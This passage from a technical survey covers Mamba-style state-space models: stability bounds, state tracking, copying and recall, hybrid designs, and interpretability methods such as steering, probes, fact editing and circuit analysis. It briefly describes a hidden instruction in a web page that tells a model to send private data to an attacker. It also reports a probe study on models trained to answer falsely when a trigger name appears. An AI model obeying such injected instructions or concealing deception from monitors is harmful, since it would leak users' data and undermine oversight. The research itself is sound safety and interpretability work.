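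Stability measures would not reveal the loss of the instruction, because the state stays bounded. Complete erasure is also the most extreme form of contraction, since it leaves the state as it would have been without the instruction. An operator could repeat the instruction at intervals, so that an erasure lasts only until the next repetition, or use a model with some attention layers.

### Tracking a changing state

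Some tasks require a model to update what it remembers as well as keep it. In state tracking, the model reads a description of a series of changes and has to work out the result. The simplest example is parity, which asks whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Each 1 flips the answer, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. A harder example is tracking the positions of five balls as someone swaps them two at a time.

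Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba models with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the five-ball problem for sequences of every length. Tracking chess moves in one common notation and evaluating program code can be just as hard. The proof assumes that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, and that the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is widely believed but unproved.

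TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, so a computer can do nearly all the work in parallel. Unrolling an SSM's recurrence gives a sum of products of transition matrices. In S4, these products are powers of one matrix, and in Mamba, the matrices are diagonal, so each product reduces to multiplying numbers. Circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product, so the diagonal transitions that make Mamba's stability easy to prove also limit it to problems in TC⁰. Transformers have the same limit, so Mamba's recurrence gives it no advantage over them in this respect.

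Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction on three tasks that each involve combining sequences of updates drawn from a set of 60. On the two tasks where the order of the updates matters, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew longer, while a single layer of an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network was enough. The transformer needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba.

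These limits apply to a single pass through the text. If a model writes down the positions of the balls after every swap, each step only has to apply one new swap to the last written positions.

### Why parity needs more than positive factors

Parity is hard for Mamba because changing the first bit of a sequence changes the correct answer at every later position. A layer that contracts at some minimum rate loses that first bit, so with finite precision it cannot compute parity for sequences of every length. This limit is separate from the theorem about the five balls, which does not rule out parity because parity lies within TC⁰.

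Keeping the bit is still not enough, because the stored value also has to change back and forth. Suppose the input is an endless series of ones, and each one has the same effect:

h_t = a h_(t−1) + b

With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the state goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. Eventually the steps become too small for the computer to represent, and the state stops changing while the correct answer keeps alternating. With a = 1, the state counts the ones and grows without limit, so the rest of the network has to learn to tell odd from even numbers of any size.

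Sarrof and colleagues had proved that models with positive diagonal transitions cannot solve parity. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended this to other linear recurrences, showing that a finite-precision model can solve parity only if at least one transition matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. A single negative factor is enough. If a 1 maps h to 1 − h and a 0 leaves h unchanged, then starting from h = 0, the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 gives the states 1, 0, 0, 1, the correct parity after each bit.

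### Negative factors

Mamba's transition factors, written s here, lie between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues replaced each with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network whose transition matrices are not diagonal. They trained all models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The table shows the best score from three runs, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

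| Model and range of eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

The change allowed both models to solve parity but only slightly improved Mamba's arithmetic. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo 3 requires a product of transition matrices that has a complex eigenvalue, and a product of real diagonal matrices has only real ones.

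They describe the modified recurrence as stable at long sequence lengths because the norm (the largest singular value) of every transition matrix is still at most 1. A product of such matrices cannot expand the difference between two states that receive the same input, but it does not necessarily shrink it. With a factor of exactly −1, the difference changes sign at every token without shrinking.

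The limit on the size of the state also weakens. In ordinary Mamba with zero-order hold, the state is bounded because each new state is a weighted average of the old state and the equilibrium c_t. If the transition changes to 2s − 1 but the weight on c_t stays the same, the new state is no longer such an average. At λΔ = 5, the transition factor is −0.987 and the weight on c_t is 0.993. If c_t alternates between M and −M, each new input has the same sign as the term carried over from the old state, and the state approaches 74M in magnitude. The state is bounded only if Δ has an upper limit.

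Grazzi and colleagues trained modified DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and modified Mamba models of 370 million parameters on ordinary text, at the original learning rate and without trouble. The modified models predicted validation text slightly worse than the unmodified ones, but the modified DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better. The change is therefore compatible with normal training, although training on ordinary text does not test the worst case.

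### DeltaNet keeps what it does not overwrite

DeltaNet's state works like a table of values that the layer looks up by key. Each token supplies a key k of length 1, a value v and a strength β between 0 and 1. For one column of the state, the update is

h ← h − β(k·h − v)k

The product k·h is the value currently stored under the key. With β = 1, the layer replaces that value with v and leaves the state unchanged in every direction perpendicular to k. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives the eigenvalues of the transition matrix as 1 − β along k and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

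DeltaNet's state therefore does not decay in every direction. If two runs differ in a direction orthogonal to all later keys, that difference persists, so the layer does not contract and its largest Lyapunov exponent can be zero. The layer cannot amplify the difference either. Each transition matrix is symmetric, so its norm equals its largest eigenvalue magnitude, which is at most 1. This prevents the unbounded growth seen in the earlier example of two alternating matrices.

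DeltaNet's state can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. If β and v are 1 and every new key is perpendicular to the current state, the squared norm of the state grows by 1 per token, so after 10,000 tokens its norm is 100. More generally, if every transition has a norm of at most 1, the norm of the state is at most its initial norm plus the sum of the norms of what each token adds. The state can therefore grow linearly with the number of tokens, but not exponentially.

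*DeltaProduct* (2025) explains that multiplying β by 2 is enough to extend DeltaNet's range to −1. At full strength, the transition then becomes a reflection, which can swap two stored numbers, as the five-ball problem requires. In tests by Grazzi and colleagues, a single layer of the extended DeltaNet fully learned the problem when each update was a swap or no change. With the original range, five layers worked only slightly beyond the training length, and Mamba did poorly with either range.

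Two successive reflections can form a rotation, which has complex eigenvalues and lets a model count modulo 3. *DeltaProduct* therefore builds transitions from products of such matrices. Grazzi and colleagues proved that, with enough of these products and layers, a model can recognise any language that a finite-state machine can recognise. The norm of each transition stays at most 1, but each step requires more computation as the number of matrices in the product grows.

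The most flexible option is to let the token determine every entry of the transition matrix. Merrill and colleagues tested such a layer, similar to Liquid-S4, and found that a single layer solved all three of their tasks on long sequences. But the matrix's norm is unconstrained, so no stability argument applies, and they acknowledge that products of these matrices could make gradients vanish or explode.

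### Rotations in Mamba-3

S4 had complex eigenvalues, but Mamba dropped them because they did not seem to help with language. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, brought them back to improve state tracking. The transition in Mamba-3 is

α_t R_t, with α_t = exp(Δ_t A_t)

where A_t is negative, so α_t lies between 0 and 1, and R_t rotates pairs of state numbers by angles that depend on the token. To compute parity, the layer can rotate a pair by half a turn for each 1 and not at all for each 0.

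Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity, 98.5% on modular arithmetic without brackets and 87.8% with brackets, on a scale where 0% means guessing. Without its rotations, it scored at most 2.3% on each task. A version whose rotations did not depend on the token also failed at parity. Rotations in fixed planes combine to the same result in any order, but the order of swaps matters in the five-ball problem. Lahoti and colleagues therefore claim progress mainly on tasks within TC⁰.

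A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so the gap between two states with the same input shrinks by a factor of exactly α_t. Mamba-3 therefore contracts at every token in exact arithmetic, but the contraction has no minimum rate. To track parity over a long text, Mamba-3 has to keep α_t close to 1.

The proof that Mamba's state stays bounded does not carry over directly to Mamba-3, because it relies on a fixed A with a smallest decay rate. Mamba-3 computes A_t from the token, so the decay rate could come arbitrarily close to zero. Lahoti and colleagues report that a fixed A performed similarly, so using one would probably restore the guarantee with little loss of performance. Mamba-3 also normalises the vectors B_t and C_t, which limits how much a token can write to the state or read from it.

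Rotations also create a new kind of sensitivity. If a change in the input alters each rotation by 0.01 radians, the errors add up to half a turn after 314 tokens. The state then points in the opposite direction, so a parity calculation gives the wrong answer. The table compares the stability of the transitions.

| Layer | Can solve parity | Gap between two states with the same input | Size of the state with bounded inputs |
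| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | No | Shrinks, with no minimum rate | Bounded under zero-order hold |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | Yes | Cannot grow | Bounded if Δ has an upper limit |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | No | Cannot grow, may never shrink | Can grow with the square root of length |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | Yes | Cannot grow, may never shrink | Can grow in proportion to length |
| Mamba-3 | Yes | Shrinks, with no minimum rate | Bounded if Δ has an upper limit and the decay rate a lower one |
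| Fully token-dependent matrix | Yes | Can grow exponentially | Can grow exponentially |

### Copying and recall

A fixed-size state limits memory even when the transitions are improved. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this by counting possible states. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values. If there are more possible texts than values, some texts must share a state, and the model will produce the same copy for all of them. To copy at least half of all random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, the state needs about L log₂ D bits. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can therefore hold at most about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

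A transformer avoids the problem because it stores more keys and values as the text gets longer. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies text by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier and outputting the token that followed them. Their trained transformers seemed to do the same with sequences of about five tokens, since accuracy fell when the text contained repeated sequences of that length.

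Mamba was worse than transformers at copying text even when its state was far from full. Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. In a test where the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped almost to zero as soon as strings exceeded that length.

Jelassi and colleagues then tested pretrained Mamba models and Pythia transformers, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on finding a person's number in a phone book included in the prompt. With at least 70 entries, the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba model, although the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The experiments date from 2024 and used small models, but the counting argument applies to any fixed-size state.

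Recall also depends on whether the query comes before or after the text to be searched. In one test, models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and output what followed it. When the short sequence was given after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it was given first, Mamba was perfect at every length tested, because it could ignore everything that did not match. Searching for a known target takes very little memory, which may also explain how Mamba solved Gu and Dao's recall task at a million tokens.

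### Adding attention layers

Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrid models, which combine state-space layers with some attention layers. Lahoti and colleagues expect linear recurrent layers to appear mostly in hybrids, for the same reason. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Their hybrids had five recurrent layers for every attention layer. The table shows accuracy in percent. SWDE and FDA test whether a model can extract facts from loosely structured documents, and the needle test measures whether it can find a short fact hidden in a long text.

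| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3 hybrid | Mamba-3 hybrid with extra normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWDE | 48.9 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| FDA | 58.4 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 65.9 | 52.4 |
| Needle, 2,048 tokens | 100 | 53.8 | 95.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Needle, 4,096 tokens | 0 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 9.4 | 96.0 |

A hybrid with only a small share of attention outperformed the transformer on both extraction tests. Mamba-3's new recurrence did not improve results on these tests, which suggests that the fixed-size state was the problem, rather than how the layer updates it.

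NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use this design on a large scale. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) says the models mostly alternate Mamba-2 layers with mixture-of-experts layers, and also include "a select few" attention layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the smallest of the three models, lists 52 layers and 31.6 billion parameters. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), a paper from outside NVIDIA, counts 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and 6 attention layers. Attention therefore makes up about 12% of all layers and 21% of those that carry information between tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a hybrid with 88 layers and 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the same architecture to 550 billion. Lahoti and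 colleagues also cite large hybrids from the Kimi team and Tencent.

The dimensions in *Nemotron 3 Super* show why NVIDIA uses attention sparingly. Each Mamba-2 layer keeps about 1.05 million numbers in its state, however long the text is. Each attention layer stores 512 numbers per token, so it needs less memory than a Mamba-2 layer for texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, but about 49 times as much at 100,000 tokens.

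Adding attention restores recall but not state tracking. If the conjecture about TC⁰ holds, a model that combines Mamba-2 and attention in a fixed number of layers cannot solve the five-ball problem for every length in a single pass, because the model is still in TC⁰.

### What the recurrent guarantees leave uncovered

The bounds on a Mamba layer's state still apply inside a hybrid model, since normalisation can limit the layer's input even if that input comes from an attention layer. An attention layer's output is a weighted average of its stored values, so it is also bounded if those values are bounded.

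In a hybrid model, contraction in the recurrent layers does not imply that the whole model forgets. For example, a web page near the start of a long text might contain a hidden instruction to send private data to an attacker. Even if every recurrent layer has lost all trace of it after 100,000 tokens, an attention layer can still read it from its stored keys and values. Attention can protect the operator's legitimate instructions in the same way, but this protection is not guaranteed. *Sessa* notes that attention becomes diluted when it spreads over many tokens. With equal weights over 100,000 tokens, each token contributes 0.001%.

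Sensitivity bounds for the recurrent layers do not carry over to the attention layers. If an attention layer stores two keys, 10 and −10, with values 1 and −1, changing the query from −0.05 to 0.05 changes the output from −0.46 to 0.46. Larger keys make this change steeper, so a certificate for the layer needs a limit on the size of its keys and queries. A small error can also make the layer attend to a different part of the text.

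Mixture-of-experts layers are a bigger obstacle to such proofs. Nemotron 3 Nano routes each token to 6 of 128 experts, and Nemotron 3 Super routes each token to 22 of 512. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other and make the output jump. A certificate that limits the change in output to a fixed multiple of the change in input cannot hold across a jump.

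A hybrid model can fail at some sequence lengths even if the bound on its recurrent layers holds for every length. In a needle test by Lahoti and colleagues, adding attention to Mamba-3 lowered accuracy at twice the training length from 50.6% to 9.4%. Adding an extra normalisation to the recurrent layers raised the hybrid's accuracy on this test to 96.0% but reduced its accuracy on FDA from 65.9% to 52.4%. They call the behaviour of hybrids complex and often unintuitive, and did not determine which type and position of normalisation is best.

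## Transformer interpretability methods that carry over to Mamba, from 2024

In 2024, several research groups used methods developed for transformers to study what a Mamba layer's state represents, which a bound on how far the state can move does not show. Most of the methods worked, at least on the small models then available. The least successful were those that trace how information moves between tokens, which is where the two architectures differ most.

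### What the two architectures share

If r is the residual stream at one token, every layer of a transformer or Mamba model updates it by

r ← r + F(r, streams at earlier tokens)

and only F differs. A transformer has attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and layers known as MLPs, which process each token separately. A Mamba block does both jobs. Its convolution and scan bring in earlier information, and its gate and linear maps process the current token.

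Steering vectors and probes act on the residual stream, regardless of what each block computes, so they need no changes for Mamba. Activation patching works on any internal value, though the researcher has to decide which parts of a Mamba block to patch. Methods that switch off a single attention head have no direct counterpart because Mamba has no attention heads.

Although these methods can be applied to Mamba, they might not have produced useful results. Steering works only if a behaviour corresponds to a consistent direction in r, and a linear probe succeeds only if a linear function of r can extract the information.

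### Steering through the stream and through the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, ran the first broad test. They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They also compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of RWKV, another recurrent language model with a fixed-size state, and Llama 2, a transformer.

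To find steering vectors, Paulo and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice questions. The two copies of each question differ only in the answer letter at the end, which matches a behaviour in one copy and is the opposite letter in the other. One question, for example, is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The steering vector for a layer is the average residual stream at the matching letters minus the average at the opposite letters. They added a multiple of this vector to the stream, usually between −3 and 3, and measured how the probability of the matching answer changed.

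Paulo and colleagues tested seven behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The largest change was 0.15 in Mamba, for answers that express a survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they reported the most effective layer for each multiplier. A model's choice between two letters is also a weak guide to how it would behave in conversation.

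Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because they compress the past into one state, but the results did not support this. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours, though more steadily, since Llama 2's response did not always grow with the steering multiplier.

The fixed-size state also allowed a new kind of steering. Paulo and colleagues calculated the same difference of averages for the recurrent state and added it to that state. This worked in both recurrent models. Combining it with ordinary steering slightly increased the effect, except on the survival-instinct questions in Mamba, where adding the second intervention slightly reduced the response. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

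Their explanation is that ordinary steering already changes the state. A vector added to the residual stream enters the next layers, whose scans write part of it into their states, so the second intervention partly repeats the first. Probabilities also flatten near 1, but this effect is probably too weak to be the explanation. If a change in the model's scores raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.65, making the same change twice raises it to 0.775, only slightly less than the 0.8 that simple addition would give.

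State steering can also work with a single intervention, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every generated token. In one example, Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a "French minus English" vector to the state just before the reply, and the model wrote the story in French. This does not show that the change to the state lasted for the whole story, because after a few French sentences the text itself would keep the model writing in French.

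### Predictions from the middle layers

The logit lens is a way to read a prediction from an intermediate layer. It takes the residual stream there, applies the model's final normalisation and converts the result into token probabilities, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first corrects the stream with a linear map and an offset trained for that layer:

TunedLens(r) = LogitLens(Wr + b)

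Training chooses W and b so that the prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for an RWKV model with 3 billion. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

At the same relative depth, Mamba's lenses were less accurate than those of RWKV and Pythia. Mamba uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, so in the first layers the lens mostly returns the token the model has just read. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this shared matrix explains the difference in accuracy. Recurrence is probably not the reason, since RWKV is also recurrent.

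### Probing models that answer wrongly

A probe could be useful for safety if it found the correct answer inside a model that gives a false one. To test whether probes can do this, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks, each with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob.

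The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The table shows the average AUROC over the eleven tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between the two class averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
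| Logistic regression on each question paired with both answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

(The paper's summary gives 0.52 for the transformer in the third row, but its own results for the individual tasks average 0.71.)

The probes therefore worked at least as well in Mamba, but their results varied widely between tasks. Across all probing methods, Mamba's average was 0.92 for judging sentiment and 0.50, no better than chance, for modular addition and squaring. The model did little better than chance on hard modular addition questions even with Alice in the prompt, so there was little knowledge for the probes to find. It scored 0.77 on squaring with Alice in the prompt, yet the probes still averaged 0.50.

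Paulo and colleagues also tried to detect when a model was in its error-prone mode. They recorded the probe outputs from all layers on easy Alice questions and flagged any question whose outputs looked unusual by comparison. This worked slightly less well in Mamba (scores of about 0.8) than in the transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

Of the steering, lens and probe experiments, the probe experiment is the most relevant to whether a language model behaves acceptably. However, the model was fine-tuned to give false answers when a one-word trigger appeared, and the researchers knew every correct answer. A model that learned to deceive in some other way might not represent the truth in the same direction when it lies.

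### Finding and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, asked where Mamba 2.8b retrieves a fact. They ran the model on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then on the same prompt with Pelé as the subject, which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. In a third run, they kept Pelé in the prompt but restored one internal value from the Jordan run. The indirect effect of that value is

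(p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

where p is the probability of "basketball". If p is 0.8 with Jordan, 0.05 with Pelé and 0.65 after patching, the indirect effect is 0.8, so the patched value restores 80% of the difference.

Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had strong effects in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers, where MLP outputs mattered at the subject and attention outputs mattered at the end of the prompt. The output of Mamba's scan resembled attention, with strong effects only at the end of the prompt, but no component of the Mamba block mattered only at the subject.

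#### Editing one matrix

Sharma and colleagues then edited facts with ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that maps an input vector k, which represents the subject, to an output vector v, which carries facts about it. To store a new output v*, one can add

(v* − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

to W. The new matrix maps k to v* and leaves any input perpendicular to k unchanged. ROME uses a more careful version of this formula and finds v* by gradient descent. If the edit makes Emmanuel Macron president of England, for example, Joe Biden should remain president of the United States.

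Sharma and colleagues tried editing facts in each layer's three large matrices: the one that feeds the convolution and scan, the one that feeds the gate, and the output matrix. They scored 2,000 edits on whether the new answer appeared, whether it still appeared when the prompt was rephrased, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same. Edits to all three matrices scored high over a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix scored highest. Scores for the gate and output matrices dropped after about layer 43.

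These results show that ROME can edit Mamba, but they are weaker evidence of where Mamba stores a fact. If editing any of three matrices in many different layers can change the answer, a successful edit does not identify where the fact was stored. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that, in transformers, the places patching identifies are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

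"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" also tests how well one linear map plus an offset, estimated from five examples for each kind of fact, can replace the model's computation from subject to answer. The replacement gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in a Pythia model of the same size. In both models it did badly where many different answers were possible.

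#### Cutting the path between two tokens

In a transformer, a researcher can stop one token from attending to another by changing a single attention score. Sharma and colleagues found no equally precise operation for Mamba. Because the scan is linear once its matrices are known, they could calculate what one token contributes to a later output and subtract it. But before the scan, a convolution followed by a nonlinear function mixes each token into the next three positions, so those positions also carry information about the token. After the subtraction, the model could often still use information from the token.

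They therefore used a less precise method, which blocked a token's influence on all later tokens by replacing its input to the convolution with an average value. Blocking the words that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", in the early to middle layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to half. Blocking the subject also lowered this probability, both in the first layers and around layers 43 to 48. This matches the transformer pattern, in which a model first builds up information about the subject and later moves it to the end of the prompt. However, the method can't isolate the path to the final token, because it also changes every token in between.

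### How Mamba picks out a name

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a circuit, a subset of a model's components that is enough to perform a task. In one of their prompts, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office, and a second sentence begins "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", the only name that appears once. They chose Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers, because it was the smallest Mamba model that did this task well, with about 96% accuracy.

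Patching values from a run with a changed name in the prompt into the original run, one layer and token at a time, had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39 (counting from 0). Deleting each layer's output in turn also pointed to these two layers. However, about half of all the layers could be deleted together with little loss of accuracy.

In a further experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the inputs to every layer's convolution and scan with values from the changed prompt, so that no layer could pass the original names between tokens. They then restored the layers one by one, each time choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always chosen first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems to work mainly on each token separately.

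#### One position late

Layer 39's scan receives a name one token after the name's own token. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's convolution could cause this shift. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's inputs separately for each relative position. The input that mattered came from the previous token, so layer 39's convolution makes the shift.

Next, they tried to change the model's answer by editing the scan's input. For each name, they averaged the scan input at the token after the name over 50 to 100 prompts. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. The model switched to the intended answer more than 95% of the time, which is strong evidence that the scan input represents names as directions that can be added and subtracted, and that the model uses these directions.

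The swap worked across the first three name positions, but averages from those positions worked much less well in the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time. The convolution cannot tell a repeated name from a new one by itself, because it effectively covers only the current token and the two before it. Its fourth weight is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. An earlier layer must therefore mark repeated names, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not identify which layer does this or how.

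The researchers also used two automated tools to search for the connections between layers that a task needs. One uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, and the other removes connections one at a time and checks the result. The smaller network the tools found answered 88% of new prompts correctly. Such tools identify which connections matter but not what they do. It is still unclear what layer 15 does and how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer. The prompts used only single-token names in four sentence templates, so the circuit for ordinary text could be larger.

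#### The same delay in another task

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found the same shift in a smaller model, Mamba-130m, on induction, the kind of recall that Gu and Dao had tested. In induction, if B followed A earlier, the model should predict B after the next A. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads. One stores the previous token's identity at each position, and the other uses that information to find the token that followed A.

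In sequences of the form A B … A, Mamba's prediction of B depends mostly on the state of layer 17. Patching that state just before the second A lowered the score (logit) for B by 8 to 10, with gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. Patching any other layer's state changed the score by at most 2.2. The information needed to predict B entered layer 17's scan at the token after B, where patching the input lowered the score by 9 to 17. Patching the input at B itself had almost no effect.

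The convolution thus combines A and B and passes them to the scan one token late, although it already has access to both at B. Neither group could explain the delay. Because of it, a researcher who patched the scan's input only at a name's own token would wrongly conclude that layer 39 does not use the name.

Wang and colleagues say the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm. They acknowledge that this comparison is qualitative and that they had no automatic measure of how similar two circuits are.

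### Comparing features with sparse autoencoders

To compare the two kinds of model more generally, Wang and colleagues needed units that exist in both. Individual neurons did not work. When they matched Pythia's neurons with Mamba's internal channels, they found almost no similarity. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

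r ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Each d is a direction, or feature, and f is how strongly that feature is active. A penalty during training keeps most of the f values at zero. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular word or website addresses.

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer of Mamba-130m and Pythia-160M, two models trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature, they then searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated best with it over a million tokens. As baselines, they made the same comparison between two Pythia models and between two sets of autoencoders for one Pythia model.

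| Features compared | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Two Pythia models trained from different random starts | 0.76 |
| Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average match only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. The comparison favours Mamba a little, because it has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many candidates per match. Repeating the comparison with an RWKV model of similar size gave slightly lower correlations but the same overall pattern.

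Much of the agreement comes from simple features. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but among the matches close to 1 that Wang and colleagues inspected, most features responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark. Any model that reads the same tokens probably needs such features. More complex features usually matched at 0.3 to 0.8, and features that matched below 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. Complex features also matched less well between two Pythia models, so the difference in architecture may not explain the lower figures. Still, features that matter for safety, such as one for deception, would probably be complex, and the evidence that complex features match closely is weaker.

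Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse*, reported even stronger agreement, with 99.98% of Mamba-130m's features aligned with a feature in Pythia-70m, but their data do not support so strong a claim. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted any overlap above 0.35 as alignment, a threshold they chose after looking at the data, and the highest overlap for any Mamba feature was only 0.41.

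The study also has no baseline for chance overlap. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would overlap by 0.38, enough to count as aligned. Because the study counts any activity above zero, it needs such a baseline to separate real matches from overlap between features that are active very often.

Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a Mamba feature that responds to unrelated things, including slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12". Its closest match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba has to combine such patterns because its state is limited. But Mamba's dictionary had 12,288 features and Pythia's had 32,768, and a smaller dictionary may also combine patterns that a larger one would separate.

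These comparisons all use the residual stream. *WriteSAE* (2026) proposes sparse autoencoders for the recurrent state itself.

### From small models to large hybrids

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have developed and tested interpretability methods mainly on transformer language models. They list steering, tuned lenses, fact editing and circuit analysis as methods that others have adapted to architectures such as Mamba and RWKV "with varying success". They also list basic questions about recurrent models that remain open, including how the state stores and updates information and how to trace causes from one state update to the next.

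The Mamba models in these experiments had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the RWKV models at most 7 billion. A small model is enough to prove that a method can work on a recurrent architecture. For example, one successful edit to a fact in Mamba shows that ROME does not depend on MLP layers. Experiments on a small model can also suggest a specific hypothesis to test elsewhere, such as the one-token delay, which already has support from two tasks and two model sizes. But the importance of layer 39 was found in one trained model, and a larger model might identify names in several places.

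Steering vectors and probes still apply to hybrid models such as Nemotron 3, because their layers share a residual stream. Tracing a fact is harder in these models, because information can reach a later token through attention as well as through the recurrent state. If a researcher blocks the recurrent path and the answer stays the same, the fact may have travelled through an attention layer.

Barez and colleagues point out another problem with mixture-of-experts layers, which Nemotron 3 also has. Patching a value in one layer may change which experts the model selects in later layers, so the output changes partly because of the patched value and partly because different experts processed it. Keeping the original choice of experts during the patched run would help separate the two effects, but the model never runs that way in normal use.

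## Reading Mamba's recurrence directly, 2024 to 2026

Residual-stream methods work on Mamba because they do not depend on how a layer moves information between tokens. Researchers usually trace that movement in a transformer by starting with the attention matrix, which lists how much weight each token gives to every earlier one. Mamba does not compute such a matrix, so from 2024 several groups derived substitutes from its recurrence, while others used the recurrence to measure which parts of the state a trained model relies on.

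### An attention matrix inside the scan

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, obtained a matrix by writing out the recurrence for one channel. If the state starts at zero, the third output is

y_3 = C_3Ā_3Ā_2B̄_1u_1 + C_3Ā_3B̄_2u_2 + C_3B̄_3u_3

In general, the weight of token j in output i is

α_ij = C_i (Ā_i Ā_(i−1) ⋯ Ā_(j+1)) B̄_j

Here B̄_j sets how strongly token j writes to the state, the transitions set how much of that survives until token i, and C_i sets how strongly token i reads it. If every transition is 0.5 and every B̄ and C is 1, the weights for three tokens are:

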